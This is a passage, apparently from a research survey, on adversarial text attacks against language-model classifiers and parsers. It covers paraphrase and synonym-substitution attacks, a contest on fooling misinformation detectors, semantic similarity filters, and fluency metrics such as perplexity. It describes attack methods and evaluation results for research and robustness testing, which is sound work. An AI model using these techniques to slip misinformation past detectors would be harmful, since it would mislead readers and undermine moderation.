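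T3 and SCPN also typically make different mistakes. When T3 fails, the sentence has roughly the right shape but has an odd meaning or contains errors such as "on 1988". When SCPN fails, it often leaves something out because the template has no room for it. It shortened a review that began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" to "so he 's filmed in a natural, unforced style", dropping two words that carry much of the sentiment. Iyyer and colleagues list this among the outputs that fooled the classifier.

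Parser errors can enter at several points. In T3, the encoder and decoder use the same tree, so a wrong link may do little harm while the sentence stays close to the original. Once the words change, the decoder may produce a word that fits a relation the sentence never had. SCPN is trained on millions of automatic parses, and Iyyer and colleagues chose a faster but less accurate parser because the dataset was so large.

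A single parsing error can also change the meaning of a paraphrase. One sentence reads, in part, "zacharias did n't deserve to die, grishanov thought, and he was aware" of the irony of his situation. A parsing error made the template inaccurate, and SCPN left Grishanov out of its paraphrase. As a result, the thought is no longer attributed to anyone, and the "he" who is aware of the irony seems to be Zacharias. SCPN kept Grishanov when it was given the full target tree instead of the template. The attack experiments avoided this error by taking their templates from a fixed list, but they still relied on a parse of the input.

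In AESOP, a wrong parse of the input can retrieve templates suited to a different kind of sentence. SUP depends on a parser even more, because it learns to write sentences that the parser maps to the target tree. That parser was about 90% accurate, so SUP may learn to exploit its mistakes. Parser errors may also distort the published rates of template matching, since a parser decides whether each output matches.

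### Tree control with large language models

Searches of arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no attack that uses an explicit parse tree to control how a large language model rewrites a sentence. The closest work, *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025), makes a language model fill in a constituency tree that the user supplies with question marks in place of words. The method has no original sentence whose meaning the output must keep, and no victim model.

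The method combines a language model with a tagger, a small model that estimates how likely a sentence is to have a given tree. For a sentence y and a tree t, the probability that the method aims for is

P(y | t) = p(y) · φ(t | y) / Z(t).

Here p(y) is the language model's probability for the sentence, φ(t | y) is the tagger's probability for the tree, and Z(t) makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the tree requires "there", a verb, an adverb, a determiner and a noun. "There is always a chance" and "There is never a reason" both have a φ of 0.99, but the first is about 3.4 times as likely under the language model, so the method should produce it about 3.4 times as often. "There is clearly a big problem" has an extra adjective, so its φ is 0 and the method can't produce it, however natural it sounds.

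Calculating this for all possible sentences is impossible, so the method writes several candidates in parallel, one word at a time. A second tagger estimates how well each unfinished sentence fits the tree. When too few candidates look promising, the method resamples them, which tends to replace poor ones with copies of better ones. Xefteri and colleagues got the best results when they also used the tree's part-of-speech tags to choose each word. An F1 score for how closely the output's phrases matched the target tree's rose from 12.3 to 93.7 for GPT-2 and from 35.3 to about 93 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The outputs became more repetitive, especially GPT-2's, and some sentences broke off because the method allows only as many words as the tree has.

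Xefteri and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the trees in a prompt. It produced a sentence with exactly the right tree in 17.6% of cases, and in 19.5% when the prompt included five worked examples. Even when GPT-4 could have copied a sentence with the desired tree from the prompt, the rate was only 31.8%. It often added adjectives, adverbs or commas, as in "There is clearly a big problem". These rates are lower than SCPN's 51.6%, but SCPN had to match only the top two levels of the tree. The GPT-4 results also don't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

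Using this method as an attack would require a constraint on meaning. Xefteri and colleagues note that p(y) can include instructions to the language model, so a user could ask for a paraphrase of a given sentence while the tagger enforces the tree, but they did not test this.

Other researchers ask a large language model for a different structure. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models represent syntax and meaning, gave ChatGPT-4 sentences with part-of-speech tags and asked for loose paraphrases with a different syntactic structure. It suggested changes such as switching between active and passive, but specified no target tree. The study discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, which left about 2,000 pairs. Prompting a model this way is easier than training a system like SCPN, but the experimenter can't choose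 which structure each sentence gets.

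## Does keeping the grammar keep the meaning?

Whether a grammatical change keeps the correct answer depends on the task. If the model under attack is a parser, the correct answer is the sentence's syntax tree, so a word swap that preserves the correct tree also preserves the answer. If the task is to judge sentiment or check facts, swapping one word for another of the same grammatical category can reverse the answer. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changes a reviewer's description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The replacements keep each word's part of speech but remove the praise.

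### When the correct answer is a tree

Replacing "quality" with "price" in "The quality of the food plummeted" changes the sentence's meaning but not its syntax tree, so a parser that gives the two sentences different trees has made a mistake on at least one of them.

Replacing a word with another that has the same part-of-speech tag can still change the sentence's syntax tree, because the correct tree can depend on meaning. In "She ate the soup with a spoon", the phrase "with a spoon" modifies "ate". If "garnish" replaces "spoon", the phrase modifies "the soup", even though both words are singular nouns.

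Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem when they attacked dependency parsers and part-of-speech taggers in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*. In their example, changing the verb turns "I am a writer" into "I fire a writer". Under a common convention, this moves the root of the dependency tree from "writer" to "fire", so the old tree is no longer correct for the new sentence.

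Their attack doesn't try to keep the tree. A neural network rewrites the whole sentence, and two other parsers supply a new answer. If A is the victim parser's tree and B and C are the trees from the two reference parsers, training rewards the network for a high value of

−f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C).

Han and colleagues call f a measure of difference, but the signs make sense only if it measures agreement. If the victim agrees with each reference parser on 60% of the links, and the reference parsers agree with each other on 95%, the reward is −0.60 − 0.60 + 0.95 = −0.25. If all three agree on 95% of the links, the reward is lower, at −0.95, so the network learns to write sentences that only the victim gets wrong. Training also rewards low perplexity and staying close to the original meaning.

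The victim parser made at least one mistake in 89.0% of the rewritten sentences on which the reference parsers agreed, compared with 40.7% of the original sentences. When people with linguistic training checked 50 rewritten sentences by hand, the rate was 72%. The attack on a tagger also reached 89.0% by the automatic measure, but only 52% by hand. The automatic and manual figures cover different sets of sentences, but the gaps suggest that the reference models often agreed on a wrong answer.

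Preserving meaning matters much less for part-of-speech tagging than for sentiment analysis. One attack on the tagger turned "Market crumbled." into "The market went." The tagger labelled "The" as a proper noun, which is wrong regardless of the change in meaning.

### How a semantic similarity filter works

In most other tasks, an attack needs a separate check on meaning. The usual one is a semantic similarity filter, which compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

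cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the product u · v is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The filter accepts a replacement if the similarity is above a threshold. Some attacks limit the distance between the vectors instead. As Morris and colleagues point out, the two rules are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). For these vectors, a minimum similarity of 0.9 is equivalent to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

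Attacks compare embeddings to filter out replacements that seem to change the meaning. A word filter compares the old word with the new one, and a sentence filter compares the text before and after the change, usually with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. TextFooler uses both, but its sentence filter covers only the replaced word and the seven words on either side. Both kinds of filter rely on the assumption that a replacement that changes the meaning moves the embedding further than one that keeps it.

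### Antonyms and synonyms for the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee tested this assumption in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* with six types of replacement. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", the first type is a synonym for the sense the reviewer intends, such as "commend". The second is a synonym for another sense of the word, such as "urge", which fits recommending that people stay at home. The third is another form of the same word, such as "recommends". The other three are antonyms, random frequent words and random rare words. They count only the first type as valid.

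The study examined the words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles. For the word filter, it measured how well a similarity threshold separates true synonyms from each of the other types. The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. The score is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

| Type that the filter should reject | Score |
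|---|---|
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |

The word filter detects antonyms almost perfectly because counter-fitting pushes them apart. It does little better than guessing on synonyms for the wrong sense, because this kind of embedding gives a word one vector for all its senses. The score of 0.433 means other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours "recommends" over "commend".

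The sentence filter did worse. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of an article with words of a single type and measured the similarity to the original. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Other forms of the same word lowered it least. Even with random frequent words, it stayed roughly above 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Other sentence encoders behaved similarly, and using the whole text instead of a window raised the similarities further. Chiang and Lee's explanation is that most encoders never learn to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words.

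An attack that relies only on the sentence filter can therefore let an antonym through. BAE has no word filter, which helps explain how it could change "this silly film" to "this wonderful film".

The filters matter because few candidates are good to begin with. On average, a list of 30 candidates from counter-fitted embeddings contained 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for a wrong sense. With BERT infilling, the figures were 0.08 and 0.36. PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet, used the right sense for about 20% of the 26,600 words it replaced and a wrong sense for 75%.

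These counts probably make the candidates look worse than they are. A program guessed the intended sense of each word, and WordNet divides senses so finely that a synonym for a neighbouring sense can still fit. Most of the words that the embeddings and BERT suggest are listed in WordNet as neither synonyms nor antonyms, and nobody judged those words by hand. The result for antonyms is more reliable, because an antonym, such as "bad" for "good", is clearly a poor replacement.

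### Thresholds based on human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes in a text preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers consider necessary. They also report that the two attacks introduced grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts.

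They then used human ratings to set stricter thresholds for TextFooler, in two steps:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity and chose 0.9 as the threshold for the word filter. TextFooler's own threshold is 0.5.
2. With the word filter fixed, they ran the attack with sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 outputs per threshold. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same.

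The resulting strict version of TextFooler also runs LanguageTool during the search. The table compares it with the original on five datasets, with BERT as the victim model. Morris and colleagues did not collect ratings for SNLI or MNLI.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Success rate, original | Success rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
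| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

When the outputs had to preserve meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks under these strict rules. A more thorough search did not change this much. Under the same rules, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded 12.0% of the time on the short film reviews, although it used about 160 times as many queries.

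The drop doesn't show that all the lost successes were invalid. Similarity separates good replacements from bad ones so poorly that a threshold of 0.9 also excludes many good ones, and a better filter would have let some of those attacks through. Some of the remaining successes are probably invalid too. Chiang and Lee found that the strict version often just changes the form of a verb, as their results for the word filter would predict, and LanguageTool misses many of these errors. In their test with wrong verb forms, articles contained an average of 4.37 wrong verbs, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

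Raters also disagreed a lot. Even at the chosen threshold, an average of only 5.6 out of ten picked the same point on the scale, so a text can average 4 although several raters thought its meaning had changed.

### How readers judged nine attacks

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 participants using more than 3,000 texts. They ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order, and never saw both versions of the same text.

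To test validity, the participants labelled each review as positive or negative. They gave 71.86% of the altered texts the original label and disagreed with it on the other 28.14%. They also disagreed with the official label of 11.22% of the untouched reviews, so the difference of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the attacks' effect.

To assess naturalness, participants judged whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. They suspected a computer in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the altered texts they suspected, they identified 45.28% of the replaced words. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

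In another part of the survey, participants saw the original and altered versions side by side. They said whether the attack had added grammatical errors and rated how well it had preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Original label kept | Suspected as altered | Added grammatical errors | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
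| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |

CLARE and BAE added the fewest grammatical errors but were the worst at keeping the label. Each scored 55.4%, when guessing would give about 50%. Both attacks use infilling, and this is its usual weakness. TextFooler added errors to half of its texts but usually kept the label. An attack can also keep both the grammar and the label, as FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack, did to some extent.

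Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors do not make a text look less natural, but they may have reversed the answers to their question about grammar. They asked participants whether a text "respects" the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors, but they seem to have counted "yes" as a report of errors. Reading "yes" as "no errors" also fits the other results better. CLARE then has the largest share of texts that respect the rules, which matches its low rate of added errors, and BERT-Attack has the smallest. On this reading, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, so errors did make texts look less natural.

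The percentages also don't describe what the attacks usually produce, because Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words. If an attack rarely produces heavily altered texts, this selection overrepresents them. That may matter little for validity, which had no measurable relation to the number of changed words, but suspicion rose with that number.

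### Automatic and human scores in a fact-checking contest

Attacks with good automatic scores can still do badly with human readers. A 2024 contest provides an example. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe how participants received misinformation classifiers and had to fool them with small changes to the input. The contest scored each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

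score = success × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Success is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text.

One of the entries was a version of BeamAttack. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) later described the attack in more detail in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. BeamAttack replaces words with suggestions from RoBERTa and can also delete them. It keeps several partly altered texts, rather than committing to one change at a time, and continues from those that most lower the correct label's score. When it has found enough versions that fool the classifier, often ten, it returns the one with the highest BLEURT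 similarity to the original.

On fact-checking texts, BeamAttack fooled an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier practically every time, with an average semantic similarity of 0.84 and a character similarity of 0.97. But when people judged a sample of its outputs, only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The semantic score is high partly because BeamAttack chooses its final output using BLEURT, the same metric the contest uses to measure semantic similarity.

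The sample of texts that people judged was very narrow. All of them came from the fact-checking task, 96% were attacks on the same RoBERTa classifier, and Fazla and colleagues don't report how many there were. BeamAttack also had the lowest human scores in the contest. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, which appears to cover all the entries, lists 318 texts that kept the meaning, 246 that changed it and 116 that made no sense, so about 47% kept it. Three annotators judged each text, and their agreement was moderate.

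Fazla and colleagues attribute the nonsense mainly to deleted words, and the changes of meaning to infilling. In one case, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The attack also often inserted words that swayed the classifiers, such as "facts" (559 times) and "advertisement" (488 times) in about 6,500 successful texts. Its changes often preserved the syntax, at least as measured by part-of-speech tags. Of 2,130 one-word substitutions from all the tasks, 43.8% left every tag in the text unchanged.

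Another entry shows that the semantic score can stay almost the same when replacements get worse. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) modified BERT-Attack to consider 72 candidates per word instead of 36 and to accept less likely ones. Against RoBERTa on claims about Covid-19, success rose from 70% to 78%, while the average semantic score stayed at 0.57. Lewoniewski and colleagues say that the additional words were less related in meaning to the originals.

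### Losing some meaning but keeping the label

An attack designer could reply that some loss of meaning is acceptable as long as the correct label doesn't change. This follows from the definition of validity in classification, and PLAT's label filter is based on the same idea.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues supports this reply for sentiment. Kuleshov's outputs scored 2.09 out of 4 for preserving meaning, yet participants gave 86.8% of them the original label. Because there are only two labels, a review can lose many details and still be clearly positive or negative.

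In fact-checking, a change in meaning is more likely to make the label wrong. The contest's labels marked whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. If the evidence gives the year a bridge opened, changing the year in the claim can reverse the label. Changing "bridge" to "tunnel" may leave a claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, so that neither label is correct. Some false claims stay false after a change, so the 63% of BeamAttack's texts with a new meaning can include a few valid attacks.

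The reply also works better for testing a classifier than for estimating a threat. Someone who spreads a false story wants readers to believe that particular story, so an altered version that is false in some other way is no use to them. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention an altered fake-news story that refers to "Donald Hobo". Few readers will take that story seriously, even if it gets past a detector.

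### Testing for meaning instead of small edits

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers should stop defining robustness by small edits. The usual definition comes from image recognition. A model f is robust around an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x and x′ are embeddings and ε is the size of the largest allowed change. This has three problems for text. Most points near an embedding don't correspond to any word, so a model can fail the test because of an input that nobody could write. Some of the points that do correspond to words may be antonyms, for which the answer ought to change. And the test says nothing about paraphrases. A model that handles every small edit of "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

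They propose semantic robustness instead. A tester chooses a linguistic rule, such as negation, and applies it to a text to produce new texts with known answers. If p is the model's usual accuracy and p′ its accuracy on the new texts, the model is robust to the rule if

average p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model needs at least 85% on the new texts. The rule may reverse the correct answer, as when "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good". The model then has to change its answer too. Such a text isn't adversarial in the usual sense, but it tests whether the model responds to the meaning. A rule that replaces "good" with "bad" would do the same while keeping the parse tree.

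La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote templates for negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm in film reviews. They trained four kinds of small neural network that reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On the negation templates, these networks scored between 40% and 48%, no better than guessing. A fine-tuned BERT model, also 90% accurate on ordinary sentences, scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm.

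Training for the usual kind of robustness, which keeps a network's answers stable under small shifts of the embeddings, did not solve the problem. It raised one type of network's score on negation from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and lowered another's score on mixed sentiment from 47% to 29%. Adding example sentences with negation to the training data helped some networks more, raising one type from 48% to 64%. The experiments date from 2021 and 2022, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the objection to the definition doesn't depend on them.

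Semantic tests need correct labels, as attacks do, and a single faulty template can mislabel many sentences. One of the negation templates produces sentences such as "This horror movie is not very bad" and labels them all positive. Many people would say this about a film they found mediocre, so a model that answers "negative" is not clearly wrong. One of the mixed-sentiment templates is ungrammatical because it puts a full clause after "Despite", as in "Despite Uma Thurman acted well". A person still needs to check each template, though this is much less work than checking hundreds of adversarial texts.

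## What do fluency checks measure, and what do they miss?

Asking people to read hundreds of altered texts is slow, so most studies of attacks use automatic checks to estimate how natural the texts are. Perplexity and grammar checkers are the most common. Researchers have also tried corrected probability scores, acceptability classifiers and, more recently, large language models as judges. These checks measure different things and can disagree about the same texts. For example, Lei and colleagues compared five attacks, including StyleAdv, which rewrites a whole text in the style of tweets, the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare or song lyrics. On Yelp reviews, StyleAdv's outputs had the highest perplexity of the five, 132.0, but the best LanguageTool result, with 0.64 fewer errors per review than the originals.

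### Perplexity

Well-written texts can have very different perplexities depending on their length, so perplexity is not a reliable measure of writing quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used the large version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 2,786 texts from Wikipedia articles rated "good" or "featured". Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and the values were fairly stable only above 100 tokens. In one example, a sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings scored 77.3 and the next sentence 187.9, but the two together scored 60.6.

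Perplexities are hard to compare across datasets whose texts differ in length. The root in the formula adjusts for the number of tokens, but not for the lack of context at the start of a text, where tokens are harder to predict. These first tokens make up a larger share of a short text, which raises its perplexity. PLAT's outputs averaged 56.8 on Yelp and 80.3 on AG News, but the Yelp reviews are almost three times as long, so the news articles may read just as well.

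Length can also matter within a dataset if an attack adds words. When Lei and colleagues let PLAT's replacement phrases be up to 15 tokens longer than the originals, instead of up to two, perplexity fell from 58.5 to 52.0, which suggests more fluent text, but the number of errors LanguageTool found rose from 0.32 to 0.42 per review.

Repetition lowers perplexity too. Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated the end of each Wikipedia text and calculated the perplexity again.

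| Change to the text | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last five tokens repeated once | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last ten tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last ten tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A few extreme values distort the averages. Repeating a single token raised the perplexity of most texts, as it should, but lowered the average perplexity by almost half. The last column is therefore more informative. It shows that longer repetitions almost always lowered a text's perplexity, probably because GPT-2 learns to continue patterns and so assigns a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared.

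Punctuation also had a large effect. In a separate test, removing the last punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690.2. Few readers would mind a missing full stop at the end of a review, but by this measure an attack that removes it would seem much less fluent than one that keeps it.

Some developers also use perplexity to screen inputs to a deployed model. These filters catch gibberish better than they catch fluent input, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges. They can also raise false alarms over code, web addresses and mathematics. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that harmless technical documentation and multilingual text can have high perplexity too.

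### Correcting for length and rare words

A rare word raises perplexity even when it is the right word. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, illustrate this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are equally fluent, but a language model will probably give the second a lower probability because "Tuvalu" is a rarer word. They propose a score called SLOR (syntactic log-odds ratio), which corrects for this:

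SLOR(S) = [ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)] / |S|.

Here p_M(S) is the language model's probability for the sentence S, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and p_u(S) is the product of those tokens' overall frequencies, regardless of context. A higher score means a more fluent sentence.

Suppose that a model gives "France" a probability of 0.02 after "He is a citizen of" and "Tuvalu" a probability of 0.0002. The sentence with "Tuvalu" then has about 2.2 times the perplexity of the one with "France", since each sentence has six words and the sixth root of 100 is 2.15. But if "France" makes up 0.0001 of all words and "Tuvalu" 0.000001, each name is 200 times as likely in this sentence as in general, so both sentences have the same SLOR. A common word in the wrong place lowers SLOR. For example, "the" is one of the most frequent words in English, but it is very unlikely after "He is a citizen of the".

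Kann and colleagues tested the score on 2,955 outputs from four programs that shorten texts. Three to five people had rated the fluency of each output from 1 to 3. The table shows how strongly each automatic measure correlated with these ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. ROUGE-L compares the output with several shortened versions written by people, while the other measures use only the output.

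| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SLOR | 0.454 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.429 |
| Average log-probability per word | 0.403 |
| Perplexity | 0.325 |

SLOR did best, but its correction for word frequency accounts for less than half of its lead over perplexity. Perplexity and average log-probability always rank sentences in the same order, because each can be calculated from the other. Log-probability correlates better only because its scale reduces the influence of a few very high values. Correcting for word frequency then raises the correlation from 0.403 to 0.454.

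Even a correlation of 0.454 is moderate, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, though the raters also disagreed with each other a lot, which limits how well any measure can do. When Kann and colleagues looked at each program separately, SLOR's correlations were between 0.26 and 0.36. Comparing texts from a single program is closer to a study of attacks, where the texts are often of similar quality.

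SLOR is not always the best correction. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (Wang, Kelly and Reitter, 2019) tests ways to predict how people rate sentences from English learners' essays. The best score accounted for the number of misspelled words and did not divide by sentence length. With a simple model that predicts each word from the three before it, this score reached a correlation of 0.528 with human ratings. Individual crowd workers' ratings correlated with the average rating at only 0.44 to 0.485. For newer language models, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that PenLP, which adjusts for length, is the best score.

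Even with these corrections, probability is not a reliable test of grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences overlap heavily. When one sentence is picked at random from each group, the grammatical one scores higher at most 75% of the time, even with SLOR, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models reached about 80% on minimal pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in the grammatical feature being tested.

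This suggests comparing each altered text's score with its original's instead of applying one threshold to all texts. The comparison is still imperfect because attacks usually change the words, whether or not they change the grammar, so a lower score may only mean that the new wording is less common.

### Counting grammatical errors

A grammar checker such as LanguageTool points to specific errors, which a person can verify. But the usual measure is the net change in the number of errors, so an attack can improve its score by removing the original writer's mistakes. This probably explains StyleAdv's result on Yelp, since StyleAdv rewrites the whole review.

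The error count also depends on how much text an attack changes. On Yelp, PLAT added 0.33 errors per review and CLARE 0.08, but PLAT edited more than twice as many words. Dividing the errors by the approximate number of edited words in an average review gives 0.9 errors per 100 edited words for CLARE, 1.5 for PLAT, 5.1 for TextFooler and 9.4 for MAYA. CLARE still has a lower error rate than PLAT, but the difference is smaller than in the raw counts. A low count is also weak evidence of good grammar, because LanguageTool missed many wrong verb forms in Chiang and Lee's test.

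### Acceptability classifiers

Another option is to train a classifier on sentences that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Acceptability, a speaker's judgement of whether a sentence is well formed, differs slightly from grammaticality. Kann and colleagues point out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but can be unacceptable to speakers, while an ungrammatical line may be acceptable in a poem or an informal message. An acceptability classifier may therefore reject some nonsense that a grammar checker would allow.

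Such a classifier needs many labelled examples of both good and bad sentences, and the labels can be unreliable. In the collection of learners' essays, a linguist gave "For not use car." the lowest of four ratings, "incomprehensible", but all five crowd workers gave it one of the two highest. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' ratings would learn to rate this sentence highly. *DaLA* (2025), which introduces a Danish acceptability test based on real-world errors, cites research suggesting that acceptability depends more consistently on grammatical rules than on how often people use a phrase. That is a reason to prefer labels from people who apply the rules carefully.

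The errors in an acceptability classifier's training data also have to resemble the errors that attacks introduce. Learners of English rarely write anything like TextFooler's "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The classifier is usually a neural network, like the models under attack, so an attacker who can query it can search for bad sentences that it accepts.

### Success rates corrected for validity

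PLAT and CLARE show that fluency is a poor guide to validity. Lei and colleagues asked 60 volunteers to judge 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews from each of PLAT, CLARE and MAYA, with six ratings for each text. The volunteers preferred PLAT's fluency and grammar to CLARE's in 33.1% of cases, preferred CLARE's in 34.6%, and rated the two equal in 32.3%. They preferred PLAT to MAYA by 45% to 26%. In automatic checks, PLAT scored better than CLARE on perplexity but worse on LanguageTool.

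The volunteers also judged whether the changes had reversed the sentiment of the original. By this measure, 77.1% of PLAT's texts kept their original label, compared with only 49.8% of CLARE's, although the two attacks had done equally well on fluency. Multiplying these percentages by the attack success rates gives a rough estimate of how often each attack produced a valid adversarial text.

| Attack | Success rate | Label preserved | Estimated valid success rate |
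|---|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 98.4% | 77.1% | 76% |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 49.8% | 48% |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 53.5% | 52% |

The success rates differ by at most 1.4 percentage points before correction and by up to 28 points after it. The volunteers thought that 39.8% of PLAT's texts and 33.3% of CLARE's kept their meaning. Counting only those texts would lower the success rates further, to about 39% and 32%.

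The estimate assumes that the volunteers' answers measure validity, but they were asked whether any change flipped the sentiment of the part it modified, not whether the whole review kept its label. One positive review begins "I love this place. I love everything there except the kabsa rice". CLARE changed the first "love" to "hate", which reverses that sentence, but the rest of the review is still full of praise and many readers would call it positive. MAYA changed the same sentence to "I know this place", which removes the praise without reversing it. If an attack does this throughout a review, nothing positive may be left, even though no change flipped the sentiment of the part it modified.

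Another assumption is that the average share of favourable answers equals the share of valid texts. Lei and colleagues averaged the six ratings of each text, so 77.1% could mean that every rater approved of about 77% of the texts and rejected the rest, or that roughly three-quarters of the raters approved of each text. Counting a text as valid when most raters approve of it could give a different figure. The volunteers also knew the original sentiment and saw the changes in bold, which may have influenced their ratings.

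Finally, the calculation treats the 100 texts as typical of all the successful attacks. This is reasonable because they were selected at random, but a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points for PLAT's label preservation and 10 for CLARE's and MAYA's. PLAT's lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of texts, but the difference between CLARE and MAYA could be.

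### Large language models as judges

A large language model can process both the grammar and the content of a text, so it can check fluency and the label together. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge its attack in this way. LBA is a hard-label attack, so it has access to the victim model's predicted class but not its confidence. It replaces random words with synonyms that have the same part-of-speech tag until the prediction changes. It then tries other synonyms at the altered positions and favours versions that score well on a combination of semantic similarity, the number of changed words, LanguageTool errors and GPT-2 perplexity.

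LBA had better perplexity and fewer added errors than four other hard-label attacks. This is weak evidence of better writing, because LBA selects its outputs partly by those two measures. GPT-4o's judgement is more independent because the search doesn't use GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to label each altered text and report whether it fully understood the content, which they treat as a sign of fluency. The table shows the results for LBA's attacks on BERT with the smallest number of queries tested.

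| Dataset | Success rate | GPT-4o's accuracy on originals | Altered texts given the original label | Altered texts fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.7% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 78.0% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87.3% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

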